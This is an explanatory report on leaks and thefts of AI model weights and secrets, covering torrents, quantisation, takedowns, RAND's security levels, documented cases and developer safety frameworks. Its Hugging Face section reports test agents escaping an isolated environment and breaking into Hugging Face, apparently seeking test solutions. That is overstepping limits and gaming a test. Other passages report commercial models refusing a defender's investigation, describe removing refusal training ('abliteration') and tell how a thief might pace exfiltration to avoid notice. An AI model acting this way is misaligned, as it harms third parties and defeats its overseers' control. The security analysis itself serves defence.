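time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The 8 is there because a byte has eight bits. For a 130 GB file, such as LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter model, over a home connection of 100 megabits per second:

130,000,000,000 × 8 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10,400 seconds, or about 2.9 hours

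A one-terabyte file takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. The same sum gives the other figures here.

| Material | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 lines of source code | 2 MB | 0.2 seconds |
| Claude Code's source map | 59.8 MB | 5 seconds |
| Largest miqu file | 48.8 GB | 1.1 hours |
| LLaMA, 65 billion parameters | 130 GB | 2.9 hours |
| All four LLaMA models | 235 GB | 5.2 hours |
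| 500 billion parameters at 4 bits each | 250 GB | 5.6 hours |
| 500 billion parameters at 16 bits each | 1 TB | 22 hours |

Shawn Presser's measurements show that the time needed to download LLaMA depended heavily on the source. On 4 March 2023 the torrent was delivering about 11 megabytes per second, enough to download the full set in six hours, according to his download page, shawwn's *llama-dl*. A server in Chicago later downloaded the full set through his script in 98 minutes. At the 220 megabytes per second he got from Meta's own servers, it would have taken about 18 minutes. He also gave an estimate of more than 16 hours for the torrent, probably from a different time, since a torrent usually speeds up as more people finish downloading and start to share.

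Unlike people downloading from a public link, who want speed, a thief inside a company's network may prefer to go slowly to avoid notice. A terabyte spread evenly over 30 days needs only about 3 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one video stream.

### Why a torrent has no central copy to delete

Suppose that 1,000 people want the full LLaMA set and a single computer sends it to them at 100 megabits per second. That computer has to send every byte 1,000 times. In a torrent, people start passing on pieces before they have the whole set. If all 1,000 people also upload at 100 megabits per second, the group has 1,001 senders:

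one source: 1,000 × 5.2 hours = 5,200 hours, or about seven months

torrent, at best: 1,000 × 5.2 hours ÷ 1,001 = about 5.2 hours

Real torrents are slower, because home connections usually upload more slowly than they download and many people stop sharing once they have the files. But each new downloader also adds upload capacity, so many downloads at once do not overload a torrent as they would a single server.

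A torrent link identifies files by a fingerprint, a short code calculated from their contents, so it does not need to include the address of a server that holds them. The software looks for anyone who has matching pieces. Some torrents use a server called a tracker to connect users, but most modern programs can also find other users through a directory spread over the users' own computers. Even if a website removes the link or a tracker stops listing it at a developer's request, people who have the link can keep exchanging pieces.

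The fingerprint also lets people share copies they got elsewhere. Presser downloaded the LLaMA files directly, then pointed a torrent program at them. The program found that they matched the fingerprint and began sharing them at once. A torrent stops working when nobody with a complete set of pieces is online, but any holder can revive it by reconnecting, even years later.

### What quantisation does to the file

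A typical quantisation program divides a model's parameters into groups of, say, 32. For each group it stores one scale, a 16-bit number, and replaces every parameter with a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes 4 bits. If the scale is 0.1, a parameter of 0.33 becomes 3, and the computer reads it back as 0.3. The model loses some quality through millions of small errors like this one. The storage comes to:

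4 + 16 ÷ 32 = 4.5 bits per parameter

Converting the 65-billion-parameter model shrinks it from 130 GB to about 37 GB, which cuts its download time at 100 megabits per second from 2.9 hours to about 50 minutes. Only one person has to do the conversion, since everyone else can download the result.

### Many people can hold a file that few can run

Downloading a model needs only disk space, but running it at a useful speed normally requires enough fast memory to hold all the weights at once, and that memory is expensive. Presser wrote on 4 March 2023 that almost nobody had been able to try LLaMA's largest model. That model usually needed a server with eight Nvidia A100 graphics cards, which he called "extraordinarily expensive" for hobbyists. Renting a single A100 cost about $2 an hour.

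A one-terabyte model would fill at least 13 cards with 80 GB of memory each. At Presser's 2023 price, they would cost $26 an hour, or nearly $19,000 for a month of continuous use. At 4 bits per parameter, four cards would be enough, at $8 an hour. These are minimums, because the software also needs memory for the text it processes, and the cards have to be connected well enough to work together. A service with many customers would need far more cards.

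The cost excludes most private individuals, but a company or government agency could easily afford it and would have the most to gain from a frontier model. Download counts are therefore a poor guide to the danger, because one well-equipped holder can make full use of a file that ten thousand hobbyists may have but cannot run.

That holder can also run the model for others. The hosting company Featherless AI, for example, offers a version of miqu, so its customers don't need their own hardware. Such a service is easier to stop than private use, because it has an address, a payment system and usually a company behind it. A developer could find the host, but the courts in the host's country might not help.

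### What takedown notices achieve

Takedown notices work best on websites that want to obey the law. On GitHub, a user who thinks a notice is mistaken can file a counter notice, and the complainant must then go to court to keep the material offline, according to GitHub's guide. The user must acknowledge in the counter notice that a lawsuit may follow, and GitHub publishes the counter notice with personal information removed. Someone who has posted leaked weights has little reason to take that risk, so a notice will usually keep the weights off that site. It has no effect on copies shared by torrent or stored on a private disk.

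A takedown notice can also encourage people to recreate the material in another form. According to Slashdot, the programmer who rebuilt Claude Code's functions in other programming languages wrote that he wanted to keep the information available without risking a takedown. People cannot easily do this with weights, which are billions of numbers that can't be reworded. They can train the model further or merge it with itself, as users did with miqu, but the result still contains the original. One miqu derivative with 103 billion parameters was still on Hugging Face in August 2026, two and a half years after the leak.

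Even a determined effort to remove copies would not restore the developer's control over how people use the model. Anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of deliberately released models by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose tendency to refuse has been removed. A stolen closed-weight model would be just as easy to alter. By contrast, Anthropic could ban and report the accounts of people it found using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, because they were using the model through its service.

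### Secrets that stay with one person

The cases follow two patterns. In the first, someone posts material publicly because they want others to have it. It spreads within hours or days, and the post also alerts the developer. In the second, a thief takes a secret and wants few people to know it.

In the OpenAI, Google and xAI cases, nobody has shown that the documents reached a second organisation. This is weak evidence that they did not, since a conversation leaves little trace. Google and xAI also found the copying through their own logs, which cover only the company's network, so they recorded files going to a private account but not who opened them afterwards.

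The known private thefts are also an unrepresentative sample, because they are the ones somebody noticed. The 17 days at xAI and 19 months at Google therefore don't show how long a successful thief typically goes undetected. If most such thefts never come to light, the typical time could be much longer.

Material can also pass quietly from one group to another, as the data stolen from Mercor did before it helped outsiders find Mythos Preview. A private theft can become a public leak, as happened to NovelAI.

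Recall has worked best when the material had spread least. The FBI could seize Ding's devices because he was one known person in California, and a court could order Li to hand over his. Neither measure can remove what a person remembers, and a search covers only the accounts investigators know about. No comparable measure exists against a torrent with thousands of unknown users.

### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

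A stolen closed-weight model gives its holder an advantage only while it is better than the models anyone can download lawfully. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. That lag equals 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, and is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

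In Epoch's data, the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed-weight Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. These estimates are uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, and the top of that range is slightly above GPT-5.5's score of 158.2.

The average gives a rough rule for a stolen weights file:

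remaining lead = 4 months − the model's age when it was stolen

A thief who stole a model on its release day could expect an advantage of about four months from the theft. Stealing it three months later would give about one month, and stealing it two months before release would give about six. For comparison, Meta released Llama 2 for free four and a half months after LLaMA leaked, and the Llama 3.1 torrent appeared one day before the official files.

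The advantage of expensive hardware also fades. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year. Someone who has a terabyte file of weights but cannot afford to run it may therefore get similar abilities at home by waiting for a smaller model.

### Why the average says little about a particular secret

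The four-month gap is for general ability, but a thief may want a specific skill. In October 2026 Epoch put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months.

In one study, AISI compared an earlier model, GLM-5.2, with closed models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks that models had to attack from start to finish. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a model released four months before it on the short tasks, and about as well as one released almost seven months before it on the simulated networks. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks, and it warned against applying either result to other abilities. It also said it could not predict from these figures whether open-weight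 models would match the large recent jump in cyber ability that it had found in Mythos Preview.

A gap of a few months can still be large in practice. When GLM-5.2 came out, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, but still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". AISI regards the gap as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If someone stole and posted a new closed model, defenders would lose that time for the abilities where it mattered most, regardless of the average gap.

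The index also measures only finished models, not documents or code. A training method keeps its value until competitors discover it or someone publishes it, which could happen within a week or take years. A record of failed experiments may help a rival for as long as the rival would otherwise have tried the same things. Chip designs probably age more slowly than models, because companies take years to design and install new hardware.

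The design ideas in leaked source code may stay useful for years, while knowledge of a security flaw is useful to an attacker only until users install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes to the Firefox web browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already visible in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. Similarly, a company that accidentally publishes its code has to fix any flaws before attackers exploit them, and a fixed version protects only the customers who have installed it.

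## What the cases show about security at AI developers

RAND (2024) offers a scale for judging how well a developer guards against theft. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, about who could steal a model's weights and what it would take to stop them.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

RAND's study lists 38 routes to the weights in nine categories. An attacker can run unauthorised code on the developer's computers, steal login details, break the system that checks them, or get around that system, for example by finding a forgotten copy of the weights. Other routes use weaknesses in AI software, networks and signals that are hard to reach, physical entry to a building, or suppliers. The ninth category, human intelligence, includes bribing, threatening and planting staff. RAND kept a route on the list if it found a real attack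 of that kind, or if enough experts thought the route likely or knew of cases that had stayed secret.

RAND sorts attackers into five types by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level for each (SL1 to SL5). A system reaches a level if it would probably stop an attacker of that type, though for SL5 RAND asks only that someone could plausibly claim this.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the developer needs |
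|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Lone professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal group, or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Few people with access to weights, software that limits copying |
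| SL4 | State hackers in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a network with no outside connection |

To sort defences into levels, the experts rated how feasible each attack route was for each type of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), against an average technology company. If a route scored above 1 for lone professionals but not for amateurs, the defence against it went into SL2. Each level also includes the defences in the levels below it.

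A developer has to cover all the routes, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose that ten independent routes each give attackers a 5 per cent chance of success in a year:

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40 per cent

If the developer closes five of them completely, the chance is still 23 per cent.

RAND concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that some of the necessary defences might take about five years to develop. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

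### Where the cases fall on the scale

RAND did not rate individual incidents, but the public facts are enough to place most of the eleven cases compared in the previous section.

| Case | Closest route | Skill the taker needed | Type of attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and SDXL 0.9 weights | Outsider with an authorised copy (probable) | Little: pass on a file | Insider |
| miqu weights | Customer with an authorised copy | Little: pass on a file | Insider |
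| Google documents; xAI files (alleged) | Employee with access | Little: copy files to a private account | Insider |
| Claude Code source | Configuration mistake | Little: open a published file | Amateur |
| Use of Mythos Preview | Supplier with access | Little: guess an address and use an existing account | Amateurs helped by an insider |
| NovelAI weights and code | Unknown; perhaps a stolen login | Unknown | Outside intruder |
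| Llama 3.1 weights | Probably a poorly guarded copy | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI research discussions | Unknown; perhaps a stolen login | Unknown | Private individual, according to OpenAI's executives |

In eight of the eleven cases, the person responsible apparently needed no more skill than an ordinary office worker. In the other three, nobody has said publicly how the material got out.

A theft that takes little skill can still be hard to prevent. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because stopping either takes a similar investment, not because they are equally skilled. It warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to an SL2 system. At SL3, people use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A restricted release cannot meet that standard because its purpose is to give people the weights. Meta, Stability AI and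 Mistral accepted the risk of copying when they chose how to share their models, so their leaks are only partly evidence of weak security.

Accidental disclosures like the Claude Code one are common. RAND cites a collection of more than 20,000 American data breaches. In over 11 per cent of them, the organisation had disclosed the information by accident. Microsoft made a similar error in 2023, when a badly configured access token exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

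The Mythos case needed little skill only because the thieves who took Mercor's data had already done the difficult part.

Linwei Ding copied about 14,000 pages using a notes application. The TanStack and Hacktron break-ins at OpenAI in 2026 required more expertise, but neither group is known to have taken much.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to algorithmic insights with the help of 20 experts. They list 44 routes, six of which are new. A former employee may talk, or someone may get information from a researcher in conversation. An attacker may also watch or record staff, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. These methods would be nearly useless for stealing a terabyte of weights, but they could reveal an idea that takes only a few sentences to explain.

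A developer at SL2 keeps weights only on servers, so a thief who steals a laptop gets none. A developer cannot centralise insights in the same way, because some exist only in messages and people's memories. The main defence for insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving people access only to the information their work requires. If a company divides its research among 20 equal groups, one stolen account exposes about a twentieth of the research instead of all of it. Account theft remains just as likely.

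The experts thought that even an amateur could use several of the routes, including exposed passwords, wrong settings, former employees, deceived staff and tampered software components. These routes succeed mostly because the defender makes mistakes. The study also warns that a company's own AI tools may reveal restricted information. For example, a coding assistant that can read the whole code base may answer a question about code that the person asking isn't allowed to see. Hacktron's researchers did something similar when they read OpenAI's private code through ChatGPT accounts connected to it.

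The five cases at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic involved research discussions, chip designs, program code and the use of a running model, not model weights. Even perfect protection of the weights would not have prevented any of them.

### Weaknesses that recur

Several developers gave too many employees access to too much internal information. The intruder at OpenAI in 2023 reached company-wide channels, and in 2026 Hacktron could read a repository open to staff on unrelated projects. In its complaint, xAI wrote that Xuechen Li had access to every part of its technology.

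Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to model weights to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical. A compromise is to let more people use the weights through software that prevents them from copying the file. This is less useful for documents, because people have to read them. Many of the documents Ding took from Google were already restricted to staff who needed them, including him.

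Developers have also relied on partners they could not supervise. Approved testers, Mistral's customer and Anthropic's contractor all received access legitimately. SL3 requires suppliers to have security comparable to the developer's own, but those suppliers have vendors of their own. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors, and from there could reach 366 companies. Attackers breached Mercor in a similar way.

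Google took 19 months to notice Ding's uploads, although its logs recorded them. He moved 129 documents to a private account on the first day, so a rule that flagged anyone who uploaded more than 50 a day would have caught him, but it could also produce many false alarms. If one employee in 1,000 exceeded that limit each day for an innocent reason, a company with 100,000 staff would get 100 false alarms a day, while a real thief might appear once in several months. Investigators therefore need other signals as well. SL3 includes honeypots, decoys that cause far fewer false alarms because honest staff have no reason to open them.

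Developers have usually decided for themselves whether to tell the public about a theft, since disclosure laws cover little of this material. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent critique, noted that OpenAI had declined to share security incidents in the past. A company may have good reason to keep quiet, because publishing details of an unrepaired flaw helps other attackers. But this does not explain silence that lasts more than a year, and a company could avoid the problem by reporting confidentially to a regulator or other developers.

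### The break-in at Hugging Face

RAND measures attackers in people, weeks and dollars, but those units are hard to apply to an intrusion in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had gained access to some of its internal data and credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out many thousands of separate actions over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was. On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own models, which it had been testing for hacking ability.

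OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual restrictions for the test and had meant to keep them in an isolated environment. OpenAI wrote that the models found a previously unknown flaw in a piece of software and eventually used it to reach a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, apparently because it might hold the solutions to the test. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, which usually means passwords and digital keys.

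Nobody has reported that the agents copied a developer's weights. The break-in is still relevant to weight theft because it used several of the same routes, including an unknown software flaw and stolen login details.

The attack also affects how to read RAND's scale. OpenAI's models took hours to do what would have taken a talented human hacker a couple of weeks, according to unnamed people quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. RAND's SL2 attacker is one professional working for a few weeks. If a program can do the same work in hours, an amateur may be able to afford it, and a system that deserved an SL2 rating in 2024 may no longer deserve one.

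OpenAI's agents had advantages that amateurs lacked, including an unreleased model and relaxed restrictions. But Hacktron's researchers broke into OpenAI the same month with help from the newly released Claude Opus 5. RAND had cautioned that its ratings described what was feasible at the time and might change substantially.

Agents also resemble insiders, since a developer runs them on its own machines and gives them access to its systems. Many of the usual measures against insiders, including background checks, confidentiality agreements and the threat of prison, are meant for people and will not work on agents. That leaves technical limits, such as real isolation, narrow permissions and monitoring that can stop an agent while it is working.

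### What developers commit to

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published frameworks that base a model's protections on its abilities. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and weight theft if a model passed a certain threshold, such as being able to help create dangerous weapons. In May 2025 it applied the third level of these protections, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

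Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aimed to make weights "highly protected against non-state attackers", including criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and, with exceptions, the company's own employees. In the month ASL-3 took effect, Anthropic widened those exceptions from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop an insider as well placed as a senior researcher.

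Anthropic changed the policy much more in version 3.0, in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only under certain conditions. One reason it gave was RAND's finding that SL5 security was not yet possible and would probably require government help.

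Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, and provides for a safety roadmap and for risk reports that outside experts can review. Outsiders may learn more about the company's security from these documents, but they have fewer firm promises to judge it against.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI will not release a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a Critical model it also requires safeguards during development. High capability in biology and chemistry, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement triggers security controls.

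AI Lab Watch wanted OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to state which attackers the company plans to resist and which it does not, as Anthropic's policy had done. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model. That omission became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its coming model, Astra. Eleven days later the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

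The 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's security levels directly. They recommended protection roughly equal to SL2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it.

| Commitment | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it leaves out |
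|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Non-state attackers, less sophisticated insiders | Sophisticated insiders, insiders compromised by a state, states that target the company |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Not specified | Not specified |
| Google, about SL2 | Amateurs and opportunistic professionals | Insiders, major criminal groups, targeted state operations |
| Google, about SL3 | The above, plus insiders and major criminal groups | Targeted state operations |
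| Google, about SL4 | The above, plus most state operations | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The exclusions accurately reflect the limits of what a company can achieve, and naming a gap is more useful than vaguely promising to keep models safe. But insiders caused much of the documented loss, so excluding sophisticated insiders leaves a serious gap. Anthropic's standard and the RAND levels that Google adopted also concern weights, so they don't directly cover documents or conversations.

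A commitment also does not prove that a company meets it. Neither RAND study measured a particular developer's security, and outsiders have mostly had to judge the frameworks by their wording. External reviews of Anthropic's risk reports could help if the reviewers can examine the company's systems and not just its descriptions of them.

### What the public record cannot show

The known cases do not give a rate of theft. A rate would require the total number of thefts, which depends on an unknown share:

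total thefts = known thefts ÷ share of thefts that become public

In three publicly known cases, at OpenAI, Google and xAI, someone took or allegedly took secrets from a leading developer and kept them private. This implies about six such thefts in total if half become public, or about 60 if one in twenty does. The public record gives no basis for choosing between these estimates.

Public leaks are also more likely to become known than thefts by spies, who try to leave no trace. RAND notes that most of the long-running intrusions typical of state hackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed added that the public had never heard of the vast majority of the best-funded state attacks they knew about. The eight of eleven cases that needed little skill therefore show that little skill is often enough, but not that skilled thefts are rare.

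Comparisons between companies have the same problem. xAI found the alleged copying within 17 days because its software kept records and somebody reviewed them. A company with poor logs might never find such a theft, and would look safer. Famous companies also attract more journalists and security researchers.

As of November 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The closest case is miqu, but Mistral described that as an old model. If someone had posted a stolen frontier model, users would probably have identified it quickly, as they did miqu, so the lack of a known case is good evidence that nobody has published one. It is weak evidence that nobody has stolen one, because a thief could have kept the file private.

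Reports from autumn 2026 are mostly about copying a model's abilities without taking its weights. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in how OpenAI compacts, or shortens, conversations so that the model can continue working. The security firm Xint found it could use the flaw to move reasoning traces, the text a model produces as it works towards an answer, from one model to another. Such traces could make distillation cheaper.

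Developers may be able to stop direct distillation fairly easily, but it is harder to stop a rival from buying other people's conversations with a model, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. US officials have called distillation "stealing". Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* said nobody knew how much of the ability of Kimi K3, a strong Chinese model, came from distillation and how much from its developers' skill.

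### The argument over tighter secrecy

People who want much stricter secrecy usually start with what a capable state could gain from theft. Methods improve so quickly that a rival who steals a few years' worth of them could save most of the cost of catching up. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case inside OpenAI in 2023. RAND estimates that the strongest defences may take five years to build, so a developer that waits until its models are dangerous will have started too late. AI agents that can find unknown flaws also make every existing weakness more urgent to fix.

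Opponents say these measures hinder research. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, measures equivalent to SL1 and SL2 are a small burden and match what many companies already do. At SL3, staff begin to notice the restrictions, which include formal compartmentalization, spot checks and a ban on using personal devices for research. At SL4, a company might restrict foreign travel, review employees' social media posts and require them to report relationships. SL5 adds vetting like that for government secrets, a ban on remote work and possibly on-site living quarters.

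AI researchers often make progress by combining results from different projects, and strict compartments make that harder. The experts in the study mostly agreed that the strictest measures would help and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the cost. Specialists with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered advanced physical protections essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or good value.

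Foreign-born staff would bear more of this burden than others. A rule about travel or foreign contacts affects an engineer with parents in Shanghai far more than one whose family lives in Ohio, even if the rule doesn't mention nationality. The US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens, so a company that copied that system would shut out many of its researchers. Some might leave for rivals or return home, taking what they know with them. The eleven documented cases are weak support for singling out foreign-born staff, because nobody has proved that a foreign state directed any of them. Limiting what each account can access would reduce losses without treating staff differently based on where they were born.

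A third objection is that ideas spread whatever companies do. Researchers change employers, other laboratories make the same discoveries, and outsiders can learn something about how a model was built once it is released. Chips may matter more than ideas. In leaked remarks to investors, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000, according to Transformer. The shortage can support either side, since a company short of chips would also gain most from stealing a method that needs fewer of them.

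Some people go further and argue that capable models should spread widely, as the think tank ORF Middle East does in response to the Hugging Face break-in. When Hugging Face investigated the attack, commercial models refused its requests because of their safety restrictions, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. The episode shows that defenders can need a model without such restrictions, but it is not enough to show that every model should be open, because attackers could get the same files and developers could instead give trusted defenders special access.

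The dispute partly depends on how long a secret would last without extra protection. If strict rules slowed a laboratory's research by 10 per cent, it would lose more than a month of progress on all its work over a year. The laboratory would probably lose overall if the rules protected one method that rivals would otherwise have discovered after two months, but probably gain if the method would have stayed secret for three years. Nobody has published a reliable measurement of either the slowdown or the time, and both will vary from one secret to another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore suggest that developers decide separately for each insight whether it deserves stricter protection.
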